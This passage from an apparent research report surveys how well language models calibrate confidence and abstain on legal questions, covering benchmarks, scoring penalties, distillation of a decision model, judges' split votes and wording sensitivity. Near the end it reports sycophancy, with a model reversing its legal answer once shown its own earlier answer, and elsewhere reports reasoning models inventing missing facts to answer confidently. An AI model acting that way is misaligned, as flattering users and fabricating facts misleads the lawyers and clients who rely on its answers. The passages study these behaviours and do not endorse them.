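Many firms cannot send client documents to an outside service. Demir therefore tested whether a small model that runs on a firm's own computer could learn to imitate Jev. The model was Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and training took about 90 minutes on one workstation graphics card. It used 10,000 CaseHOLD items, some with the right holding removed, and Jev's probabilities for the options in each. Training adjusted Qwen's own probabilities $q_o$ to bring them close to Jev's probabilities $p_o$, by minimising

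$$\sum_{o} p_o \log \frac{p_o}{q_o}$$

where the sum runs over the options $o$. The result is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. For comparison, Demir trained another copy on the correct answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong picks | False abstentions | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 43.6% | 21.8% | 58.1% | 0.658 | 0.504 |
| Trained on Jev's probabilities | 63.8% | 31.2% | 24.6% | 0.777 | 0.025 |
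| Trained on correct answers | 74.9% | 38.1% | 7.2% | 0.889 | 0.023 |
| Jev itself | 63.9% | 30.1% | 26.2% | 0.784 | 0.056 |

The copy behaved almost exactly like Jev, although its training did not use the correct answers. It was better calibrated than Jev but no better at identifying items that lacked a right holding. Before training, Qwen had the fewest wrong picks in the table, but only because it chose "none of these" for most items, whether or not the right holding was there.

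Training on correct answers gave a much more useful model overall, with an AUROC as high as pplx-decider's. Correct answers are easy to get for this task because judges state the holdings in their opinions. Training on another model's probabilities makes more sense when a lawyer would have to label each example by hand. The firm would still need some labelled questions to test the resulting model, since it also learns Jev's mistakes.

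### When decision models are too confident

Jev's probabilities are well calibrated on average. *General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 model configurations on 10,938 questions from ten fields. Jev had an ECE of 0.053, lower than that of any generative model tested, including GPT-6 Sol at 0.131. But in law, medicine and finance, the best decision model was three to six percentage points less accurate than the best generative one.

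Jev was overconfident when the evidence left several answers open. Duan and colleagues gave it 100 problems, each with four possible labels, where the odds of each label were known and nothing indicated which one was true. Jev picked the most likely label every time but assigned it an average probability of 89%, when the true figure was 36%. Most test questions have one definite answer, so this fault can easily go unnoticed in an average over thousands of them.

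*TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result when a deciding fact was missing. Jev was underconfident on ordinary questions. One task was to set the priority of a customer's complaint under a written rule that depended partly on the customer's service tier. Without the tier, two priority levels fitted equally well, but Jev still put an average probability of 0.89 on a single level. The open Kev models put only 0.28 to 0.51 on theirs. Demir cites another audit, by Shankaranarayana, Runje and Jannink, in which Jev's confidence could stay high with no relevant information. An agency that used Jev on incomplete benefit claims could therefore get a high probability for a decision the facts don't support.

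Out-of-date information causes a related problem. In *What Can't Jev Decide?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Jev logs of people joining and leaving projects, with a summary that left out the last change. Jev usually followed the summary even though the log contradicted it. Its confidence predicted its errors well on real tasks (an AUROC of 0.94), but barely better than chance when the errors came from the summary (0.53). In legal research, a case summary written before a higher court overruled the case could mislead a model in the same way.

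These studies also make it doubtful that Jev is cautious in general. On items in *TypedBench* with no right option, it chose "none of the above" only about half the time, while the Kev models almost always did. When Yang and colleagues let it pass questions to a stronger model, it did so on only 3 of the 40 questions it got wrong. In *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), most of the 23 models tested had trouble detecting that the correct answer was missing. Jev's high abstention rate on CaseHOLD may therefore come from the task or the wording of the sixth option. Demir also used a newer version of Jev than *TypedBench* and Yang and colleagues did.

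Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each holding might help. In *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (2026), Jev's yes-or-no probabilities were closer to known true probabilities than its multiple-choice ones. Du and colleagues asked about each option separately, rescaled the "yes" probabilities to add up to 1, and found that the answers Jev was most confident in were more often right. Demir asked one multiple-choice question per item. With five separate questions, all five holdings could get a low probability, which could be a sign that the right one is missing.

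### Contracts that do not mention the point

In ContractNLI, a contract review task, a model reads a confidentiality agreement and labels 17 statements, such as whether the recipient may copy confidential information, as supported, contradicted or not mentioned. The "not mentioned" label is the equivalent of "none of these". *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared Jev with nine generative models on 123 contracts. Jev labelled 77.4% of the 2,091 statements correctly, while the seven generative models that ran on their developers' servers scored between 79% and 83%. Jev was by far the cheapest, at about $0.0002 per contract. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored five percentage points higher than Jev at about six times the price.

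The averages do not show that Jev often fails to recognise when a contract does not mention a point, which matters for abstention. In a follow-up on 93 of the contracts, the researchers asked four models about one statement per contract, twelve times each, in four formats. When the contract did not address the statement, Jev was right 59.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 84.9%. Jev often answered instead that the contract contradicted or supported the statement. On CaseHOLD it made the opposite error, choosing "none of these" too readily.

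Asking Jev again did not help. It gave the same label all twelve times for 84 of the 93 statements, and 17 of those labels were wrong. Of these 17 errors, 13 were on points the contract did not mention. Taking a majority vote of three answers slightly lowered Jev's accuracy. A second model is more likely to catch such errors if it makes different ones. Jev and Sonnet seem to make different errors, since Jev was right on 92% of contradictions and Sonnet on only 66%, although just 13 of the 93 statements were contradictions.

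## Penalising wrong answers and stating a confidence threshold

Most tests that developers use to compare language models reward guessing over abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is a main reason models keep guessing. Suppose one model answers "I don't know" whenever it is unsure, and another is identical except that it always guesses. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, the guesser can't score lower and will usually score higher. Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average. This also holds for a model with a search tool, so a legal research product has the same incentive to guess whenever its search finds nothing useful.

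Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks. Nine mark answers as either right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but under its grading guide an abstention may score lower than a fair response that contains hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding specialised hallucination tests won't help much while the main benchmarks still favour guessing.

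Some wrong answers originate in pretraining, when a model learns the patterns in a large body of text, because some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues show that the model's hallucination rate on such facts after pretraining should be at least the share of them that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% wrong. Case citations are probably similar, because nobody can work out a decision's volume and page number from its content, and few documents mention a minor trial court decision. This may be part of why the chatbots in the Stanford and Yale test did worst on district court cases, although Kalai and colleagues did not study law. Later training could teach a model to abstain on such facts, but accuracy scoring discourages this.

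### The answering threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the rule in the prompt. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is the stated threshold. If an answer has a probability $c$ of being right, its expected score is

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Answering is better than abstaining when the expected score is above zero. Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $c(1-t) - (1-c)t > 0$, which simplifies to $c > t$. The model should therefore answer only when its confidence $c$ is above the threshold $t$.

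At $t = 0.5$, a wrong answer loses 1 point. An answer with a 0.6 chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2, so the model should give it. At $t = 0.9$, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and the expected score of the same answer is 0.6 − 3.6, or −3. At a confidence of 0.85 the model would still lose half a point on average, while at 0.95 it would gain half a point. At $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3 points, but the paper prints 2, which doesn't match its own formula. A threshold of zero removes the penalty and brings back ordinary accuracy scoring.

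The threshold can change which model looks better on a legal test. On the test of whether one case had overruled another, GPT-5 answered nearly every question, while Gemini Pro abstained on more than half but was rarely wrong when it answered. The table shows their results as points per 100 questions.

| Scoring rule | Cost of a wrong answer | GPT-5 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0 | 75 | 42 |
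| Threshold 0.5 | 1 | 52 | 40 |
| Threshold 0.9 | 9 | −134 | 23 |

Gemini Pro scores highest once the threshold passes about 61%. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-5, which might have abstained more if the prompt had mentioned a penalty.

A system that declines every question scores zero at any threshold, so a negative score means that it would have been better not to answer at all. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives a convenient formula for checking this. On a scale where a right answer earns $1-t$ and a wrong one loses $t$, the average score is

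$$\text{coverage} \times (1 - \text{selective error rate} - t)$$

A system's score is positive only if the share of correct answers among those it gives is higher than the threshold. The four systems in the 2024 study of legal research tools got 53% to 79% of their answers right, so all of them would score above zero at a threshold of 0.5 and below zero at 0.9.

Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does, but consider this impractical for a general benchmark because the harm depends on the user and the task. Their scheme gives every error on a question the same weight, but in law a wrong filing deadline can end a claim, while a wrong date for an old decision may not matter. The scheme also leaves out questions that depend on information missing from the prompt, such as the date the tenant gave her landlord an address.

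### AA-Omniscience and its law questions

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, subtracts points for wrong answers and has a section on law. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields. Models answer from memory, without search or other tools. The score, called the Omniscience Index, is

$$100 \times \frac{\text{right} - \text{wrong}}{\text{all questions}}$$

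A wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, while partly right answers and abstentions score zero. Answering therefore raises the expected score when an answer is more likely to be right than wrong. This puts the confidence threshold at 50%, though it can be slightly lower if the answer might be partly right. According to the prompt, it is better for a model to be clear that it doesn't know than to answer wrongly, but the prompt doesn't include the size of the penalty. A model that answered only when it was at least 80% confident would be following this instruction sensibly, but it would lose points by withholding answers that were more likely right than wrong.

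An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out those that were too easy or ambiguous. Each question has a short, exact answer. One law question is which 2020 Privy Council case dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law, and another is which county contained the 79-acre farm in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 Arkansas case. Questions in most fields are not allowed to depend on the details of a particular source, but law questions can refer to specific sections and provisions. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from the United States, the United Kingdom and other English-speaking countries.

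The law section therefore tests recall of legal facts, much like the simpler questions in the Stanford and Yale test. A high score would not show that a model can apply a statute to a client's situation or recognise that a fact is missing.

Little detail has been published on law alone. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best law score in November 2025. Artificial Analysis normalises scores within each field, so they show how models compare in law but not how often they are wrong. It has released 600 of the questions, but Jackson and colleagues warn that this set is too small for reliable results by field.

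Across all subjects, the best score in November 2025 was 4.8. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a system that declined every question would have ranked fourth. By September 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44. Claude Fable 5.1, at its maximum reasoning effort, scored 43 and answered 67% of questions correctly.

Fable 5.1's error rate can be calculated from these two figures. The index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model gave wrong answers to about 24% of the questions (67 minus 43). That is about 73% of the 33% it did not get right (24 divided by 33), a figure Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. The table applies the same arithmetic to three models from the 2025 paper. All the figures cover all subjects together, and some are approximate because the published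 numbers are rounded.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or abstained | Index | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 | 73% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (November 2025) | 36% | 31% | 33% | 4.8 | 49% |
| GPT-5, high effort (November 2025) | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 | 81% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (November 2025) | 16% | 22% | 62% | −6 | 26% |

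Fable 5.1's index is about 38 points higher than Claude 4.1 Opus's. About 31 of those points come from more right answers and 7 from fewer wrong ones. Of the questions each model didn't get right, Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers to a larger share than Opus did. This suggests that the newer model improved mainly by knowing more, not by better recognising what it didn't know. The comparison isn't exact, though, because the questions Fable 5.1 still misses are probably harder, and Artificial Analysis may have updated the question set.

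A score of 43 also depends on the mild penalty. Excluding partly right answers, about 74% of Fable 5.1's answers were right, so the same answers would score below zero at any threshold above 74%. At a threshold of 90%, it would lose about 149 points per 100 questions. The model might answer less often if the prompt stated that threshold.

### Low hallucination rates from models that rarely answer

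The lowest hallucination rate in September 2026 was 1%, for the small model MiniCPM5-1B. The rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not get right, so every abstention lowers it. A model that gets four out of 100 questions right, gets one wrong and declines the other 95 has a hallucination rate of 1 in 96, or about 1%, but it is useless for nearly every question. MiniCPM5-1B probably got its low rate by abstaining often too, since a model of its size is unlikely to know many of the answers.

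Of the answers that were clearly right or wrong, about 58% of Claude 4.5 Haiku's were wrong, compared with 56% of GPT-5's. A lawyer would therefore have had about the same reason to doubt an answer from either model, even though Haiku's rate of 26% was far lower than GPT-5's 81%. Haiku's advantage was that it gave far fewer wrong answers in total, which matters if the lawyer can use a search tool for the questions Haiku declined.

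### Whether models follow a stated threshold

The penalty could improve training and testing even if models can't calculate with it. But a lawyer who tells a chatbot to answer only when it is 90% sure needs the model to apply that threshold. None of the tests of this ability has a dedicated set of legal questions.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models they would gain 1 point for a right answer, lose up to 100 for a wrong one and score 0 for abstaining. A penalty of 10 implies a confidence threshold of 91%, and a penalty of 100 implies 99%. The questions came from school mathematics, graduate-level science and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. The models answered almost every question, whatever the penalty.

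The models' stated confidence was often too low to justify answering. On HLE, GPT-5 nano's confidence averaged only 51%. At penalties of 10 or more, its decisions to answer or abstain were consistent with the threshold and its stated confidence just 19% of the time. Instructing the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference for any of them.

Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, discarding every answer whose stated confidence was too low for the penalty. This improved the scores of all ten models on HLE. GPT-5 nano's average, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.69 to almost zero, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from −0.52 to −0.17. But every model still scored below zero, so declining every question would have scored higher. An external threshold can't fix stated confidence that is much too high, such as Gemini 3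 Flash's, which averaged 89% with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.50.

A model's confidence can still influence which questions it declines, even when the stated penalty has little effect on how many it declines. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that stated confidence helped predict which questions a model declined in all four models tested, even after controlling for a separate, calibrated measure of confidence.

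Rewarding abstention seems to work better than punishing errors. *I-CALM* opens with an example about the deadline for an injury claim but tests only general knowledge. Its prompt offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for an abstention. With confidence $c$, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when $c - (1-c) > 0.4$, or when $c$ is above 0.7. The prompt also asked for a confidence score and listed five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence.

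With this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions in PopQA, which includes many obscure facts, compared with 97% under a plain prompt. The share of its answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 36%, but the resulting accuracy of 64% was still below the break-even point of 70%. Under the announced payoffs, it averaged about 0.34 points per question, less than the 0.4 it would have earned by declining every question. The other two models in the main comparison also averaged less than 0.4.

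Tests with more extreme scoring suggest that GPT-5 mini was responding to the reward without calculating the threshold. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 points left the share of wrong answers at about 42%. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 points lowered it to about 29%. At that reward, abstaining always scored higher than answering, because a right answer earned only 1 point, but the model still gave about two thirds of the right answers it had.

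Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the effect of the stated threshold from the effect of the prompt's wording. The main test used 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) and general-knowledge questions. A right answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention $t$, which gives the same threshold as the penalty rule. Moon ran the prompt at several thresholds, with and without a line that told the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain".

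At a threshold of 0.75, adding that line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, but the models already abstained on 93% of questions at 0.5, so there was little room for an increase. Without the line, abstention fell by 5.5 points as the threshold rose, when it should have risen or stayed the same. One model was inconsistent on 40% of questions, declining them at one threshold but answering them at a higher one.

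Not knowing their own confidence does not fully explain the models' behaviour. In a separate test, Moon showed them their own earlier answers, stated the probability that each was right, and asked whether to give that answer. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly), the models averaged 0.037.

Larger models respond more to a stated threshold, but still not correctly. Moon describes a later test by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more often as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four still scored worse than a system that always abstains. Models can also abstain too often. In another test Moon cites, GPT-4o declined 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%.

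Training a model to follow the threshold had mixed results. Moon trained one of the small models to answer or abstain at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.3, an untrained threshold, it answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% at the stricter 0.5. The trained model's behaviour also depended on the exact wording of the prompt. At 0.75 it answered only 1% of questions, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised this to more than 93%.

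Applying the threshold outside the model at least guarantees that raising it never leads to more answers. Moon did this by asking each model whether its answer was true, then correcting the resulting probability using questions with known answers. At a threshold of 0.5, the models answered 46% of questions and were right on 71% of those. When Moon derived the correction from one set of trivia questions and applied it to a more obscure set, the score at a threshold of 0.75 fell below zero.

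A chatbot told to answer only when it is 90% sure may decline many questions just because it has permission to decline, not because of the threshold. A firm could test this by asking the same legal questions with stated thresholds of 50% and 90%. If the model follows the threshold, it should decline at 90% every question it declined at 50%, and usually some others.

### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

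The threshold tests mostly use questions that have an answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests what models do when a question has no definite answer. It combines 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions in total. These questions may rest on a false premise, lack a necessary detail, depend on personal opinion, have no known answer or ask about events after the model's training. The benchmark includes medical questions but no legal dataset, although false premises and missing details are common in law.

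Kirichenko and colleagues counted a response as an abstention if it avoided a direct answer, for example by pointing out what was missing. They tested 20 models and found that larger ones were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Performance ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost zero on one of the medical sets.

Two models trained to reason at length abstained 24% less on average than the versions they were built from. They also abstained less in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training focuses on. For some of these questions, the researchers had deleted all the information before the final question, much as facts were deleted from benefit claims in the Colorado study. The reasoning models often invented the missing details and gave a definite answer, even when their written reasoning had expressed uncertainty. Letting them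 reason for longer made their answers more accurate but generally made abstention worse.

A likely explanation is that training rewards models for reaching a correct final answer on problems that always have one. Kirichenko and colleagues found some support for this in open models released after each stage of training. The stage that rewarded checkable answers reduced abstention. A carefully written system prompt increased abstention, though they doubt that a prompt can solve the underlying problem.

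The models in AbstentionBench date from 2025 or earlier, so its 24% figure may not apply to the reasoning models of late 2026. Later work suggests that the problem persists in some form. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have an internal signal of whether a problem can be solved but often fail to abstain when it can't. *UtilityBench* (October 2026) still describes reasoning models as having difficulty abstaining, even when they recognise a flaw in the question.

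The closest legal evidence is the Colorado test, where step-by-step prompting made GPT 5.2 worse at deferring on incomplete claims. However, that comparison varied the prompt, not the training.

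## Legal questions on which judges disagree

A calibration test needs an answer key. A statute or court record supplies one for a filing deadline or a case citation. But when competent judges apply the same law to the same facts and reach opposite results, there is no agreed right answer. Researchers usually count the court's ruling as correct in these cases. The test then measures whether a model can tell which side won, and a 2–1 decision counts the same as a unanimous one.

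### Three meanings of "70% likely to be illegal"

When the law is unsettled, a claim that something is "70% likely to be illegal" can mean at least three things:

- A forecast of the court: if someone brought the case, there is a 70% chance that the court would rule the act illegal.
- A share of interpreters: 70 out of 100 reasonable interpreters of the law would call the act illegal.
- Confidence in the best reading: the person or model giving the number is 70% sure that the law, correctly read, forbids the act.

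Suppose the statute in the tenant's imaginary state requires a landlord to "provide" the list of deductions within 30 days, and bars a landlord who misses the deadline from keeping any of the deposit. Her landlord mailed the list on day 29, and it arrived on day 32. He may keep $400 for cleaning only if mailing the list counts as providing it. The table gives invented probabilities that keeping the money is illegal.

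| Meaning | Probability | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of the court | 0.90 | The appeals court that binds the local judge has held that the list must arrive in time. |
| Share of interpreters | 0.55 | Lawyers who stress the statute's purpose mostly side with the tenant, and those who stress its wording mostly side with the landlord. |
| Confidence in the best reading | 0.30 | Another section uses "deliver" where it clearly means arrival, which suggests that "provide" requires less. |

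All three numbers could be reasonable at the same time. A lawyer deciding whether the landlord should settle needs the 0.90, while one preparing an appeal to the state's highest court would care more about the 0.30. If that court overruled the appeals court, the forecast would drop immediately, even though the statute's wording stayed the same.

Researchers can check a model's forecast of a ruling against the court's decision, and its estimate of the share of interpreters who favor a reading against a survey of lawyers. They have no comparable way to test its confidence that a reading is the best one, because anyone grading the answers would be relying on their own reading.

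### Judges' votes as a target

Judges' votes at the European Court of Human Rights can be used to test a model against both the ruling and the amount of disagreement. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2024) collected the votes on 17,604 alleged violations of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges split on only about 7% of them. Most contested cases go to a chamber of seven judges, where a large share of the split votes had a single dissenter.

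The team trained LegalBERT, a small language model for legal text, to predict violations from the facts of a case and the articles the applicant relied on. It measured expected calibration error (ECE) against the court's rulings. It also measured how far the model's probabilities were from the judges' votes:

$$\text{distance} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{k} |p_k - v_k|$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability the model assigns to outcome $k$, and $v_k$ is the share of judges who voted for it. If six of seven judges find a violation, the vote share for a violation is 0.86, and a model that assigns a violation a probability of 0.60 differs from that share by 0.26.

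The test set had 1,463 unanimous votes and 112 split ones. The table compares the original model with two attempts to improve it. One rescaled its probabilities to make them less extreme, and the other trained the model on vote shares instead of rulings.

| Version | ECE, unanimous | ECE, split | Distance from votes, unanimous | Distance from votes, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on rulings | 0.233 | 0.299 | 0.251 | 0.410 |
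| Trained on rulings, then rescaled | 0.030 | 0.080 | 0.372 | 0.283 |
| Trained on vote shares | 0.220 | 0.285 | 0.247 | 0.407 |

Rescaling nearly eliminated the calibration error on unanimous cases but moved the model's confidence further from the judges' votes. Being calibrated and matching the vote share conflict whenever a model makes mistakes on unanimous cases, because the vote share is always 1 but calibration requires lower confidence. In a split case, calibration can instead require confidence above the vote share. A model that could perfectly predict a 4–3 ruling should give it a probability of 1 as a forecast, but 0.57 to match the share of judges in the majority.

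Rescaling brought the model's probabilities closer to the judges' votes on split cases, but Xu and colleagues do not count this as a real improvement, because the method flattened nearly all the probabilities regardless of how divided the judges were. Training on vote shares barely helped, probably because 93% of the votes were unanimous, and in those cases the shares were identical to the rulings. The model found split cases harder than unanimous ones, but among split cases there was no significant correlation between how hard a case was for the model and how much the judges disagreed (−0.07).

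Votes are also an imperfect measure of legal ambiguity. Judges disagreed more when the applicant was vulnerable or the state had a strong democratic reputation. They disagreed slightly less in cases the court later designated as key, which often raise new legal issues. A panel of seven is small, and if each judge independently had a 90% chance of finding a violation, the panel would still be unanimous about 48% of the time.

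The team tested LegalBERT, an older kind of classifier that writes no text, and did not test large language models, so the calibration figures may not apply to current chatbots. But the conflict between predicting a ruling and matching the judges' votes would affect any model.

### Ambiguity as disagreement among interpreters

Most legal rules have no recorded votes. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, propose creating a panel of "reasonable interpreters" and measuring how much they disagree. A way of interpreting a rule counts as reasonable if it relies on the rule's text, has legal or practical support, and is free of contradictions. The ambiguity of a rule in a given situation is the entropy of the panel's judgments:

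$$H = -\sum_{y} P(y)\log_2 P(y)$$

where $P(y)$ is the share of interpreters who reach judgment $y$. For a yes-or-no question, entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the panel splits evenly. A 4–1 split gives 0.72 and a 3–2 split gives 0.97. Entropy does not show which side has the majority, so a rule that four of five interpreters consider broken scores the same as one that four of five consider satisfied.

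The team tested 56 rules for chatbots, adapted from the principles Anthropic published for its Claude models. Five open-weight models judged whether replies in real chatbot conversations followed each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, including one that required a reply to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of conversations.

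Courts limit such disagreement with canons of interpretation, which are conventions for reading legal texts. He et al. gave the models similar instructions, such as to read a rule narrowly or broadly, and tested them on the five most disputed rules and 5,000 conversations. The models generally disagreed most, or nearly the most, without an instruction. How much each instruction reduced disagreement depended on the rule.

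Rewriting the rules worked better. The panel here was a single model following twelve different interpretive instructions. Changing "minimize overall threats to humanity" to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" lowered average entropy from 0.413 to 0.033. Another rule required replies to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery. Revising it to prohibit only promoting or condoning them lowered entropy from 0.265 to 0.027.

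Most of the seven people who reviewed the rewritten rules saw no substantial change in meaning. But a reply about a cake recipe would fail a rule that requires discouraging torture and pass one that only forbids condoning it. The interpreters may agree more on the new rule simply because it demands less. He et al. acknowledge that greater consistency does not guarantee that a rule still reflects its author's intent.

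It is also unclear whether a panel of models can substitute for a panel of lawyers. Models may disagree because one of them misinterpreted the conversation, or agree because they were trained on similar text.

### Repeating the same legal question

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) used 500 US federal appeals cases in which one judge dissented. They had OpenAI's o1 summarise the facts and both sides' best arguments and change the names. They then asked three models which party should win, twenty times per case, with settings that minimised randomness.

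| Model | Cases where the answer changed | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

Claude was the most consistent model but agreed with the court only slightly more often than chance. If the share of its answers that matched each other were taken as its confidence, it would average at least 0.95, while its accuracy was about 0.53. That share would also be a poor estimate of how many interpreters agree with an answer, since only two of the three appeals judges supported each ruling. The near-chance accuracy is partly due to the test, because o1 was told to present both sides as equally strong. The judges also had the full record.

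If the models changed their answers because the law was ambiguous, they should have done so on mostly the same cases. Those cases overlapped little, and the correlations between the models' consistency were only 0.12 to 0.18. The models also agreed with each other 70% to 79% of the time, much more often than they agreed with the courts. Both results are reasons to doubt that disagreement among models measures how much lawyers would disagree.

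A legal expert who compared pairs of opposite answers from the same model found no unsound analysis in them. In one commercial speech case, the outcome depended on whether a restriction was broader than necessary to serve the state's interest. The models sometimes concluded that it was and sometimes that it was not.

### Changing the wording

Small changes in a question's wording can also change a model's answer. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) reports that Jonathan Choi (2025) had a model write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract scenarios and found that several models' judgments varied considerably with the wording.

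Purushothama and colleagues controlled the wording more tightly. They used 138 insurance scenarios, such as whether cover for "accessories" includes a GPS device in a car, and asked each question in nine ways. One version swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes", while others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement. They tested 15 models, giving 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. The model gave the same judgment every time in only 9 of these combinations.

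That figure makes models look worse than they would in ordinary use. Some questions had double negatives that would confuse people too, and most of the models were small or had little training beyond predicting text. But even without the four most troublesome wordings, answers were unanimous for only a third of the scenarios.

More than 1,300 people in the United States had answered the scenarios, so the team could also test whether the models predicted the share of ordinary readers who would consider a loss covered. This is a version of the interpreter share, with members of the public instead of lawyers. GPT-4 predicted it best, explaining 60% of the variation in people's answers. With a threshold chosen using those answers, GPT-4 matched the majority view in 83% of scenarios, while always answering "covered" would have matched it in 61%.

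In one scenario, a sculptor's bathtub cracked and the paint in it damaged her walls. Her policy covered a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured the answer that the damage was covered, but only 17% of people did. Purushothama and colleagues warn against treating the probability a model assigns to the word "yes" as confidence that the answer is right.

Newer models may be more consistent without being more accurate. Purushothama and colleagues describe a follow-up by Petersen and others in which GPT-5, when it reasoned before answering, was fairly robust to changes in wording but still did not closely match people's judgments. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026) concludes that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers.

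### Hearing arguments from both sides

A judge hears competing arguments and should respond to good ones. The probability a model assigns to a legal answer should therefore change when someone raises a strong new point, but not when the same points come in a different order. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested both effects on 15 split appeals decisions from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models wrote arguments for each side, and 20 model configurations acted as judges.

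Each advocate model was randomly assigned a side, so each should have won about half the time if argument quality made no difference. Stronger advocates won 58% to 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and over 90% of the time.

The table shows five of the judges. The second column gives the share of trials in which the winner changed when the researchers reversed the order of the parties and arguments. For the last two columns, a model first decided a case without arguments, then received an argument for the opposite result, either alone or with its own earlier answer.

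| Judge | Order reversed | Opposing argument alone | Opposing argument and its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, more thinking | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more thinking | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, reasoning | 24% | 74% | 46% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 82% | 77% |

Gemini's 11% may be ordinary variation between runs. Without any arguments, Gemini gave its usual answer 92% of the time, and two runs of a model that consistent can differ up to about 15% of the time. Claude gave its usual answer 97% of the time. Ordinary variation would therefore explain differences of at most about 6%, so the order of the arguments probably did affect Claude's decisions.

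Claude rarely changed its answer when the prompt contained only the opposing argument, but it did so more than half the time when the prompt also included its earlier answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to go along with the user. A lawyer who argues with a chatbot until it changes its answer may therefore learn little about the law.

Low persuadability is not always good either. Stronger advocates had little advantage when GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning was the judge, but the other results suggest that the model could not tell strong arguments from weak ones and often chose almost at random.

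A developer could average a model's answers over different wordings and argument orders to get a steadier probability. The average would still need testing against real rulings.

### How well lawyers forecast their own cases

Lawyers are not perfectly calibrated either. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked US lawyers with a case due for trial to name the minimum outcome they would consider a win and estimate their chance of achieving it. The researchers later obtained the results of 481 cases. Average confidence was 64%, and the lawyers met their goals 57% of the time.

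The errors at both ends of the confidence range were larger than the modest gap between the averages suggests. Lawyers who gave themselves a chance of 45% or less averaged 27% confidence but succeeded in nearly 48% of their cases. Those between 46% and 65% were fairly well calibrated, and those above 65% were overconfident. UCI News' *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds* reports that lawyers who were 86% to 100% confident succeeded only 70% of the time. Confidence was still somewhat informative, since the most confident group succeeded more often than the least confident one, but success rates varied much less than the lawyers' estimates.

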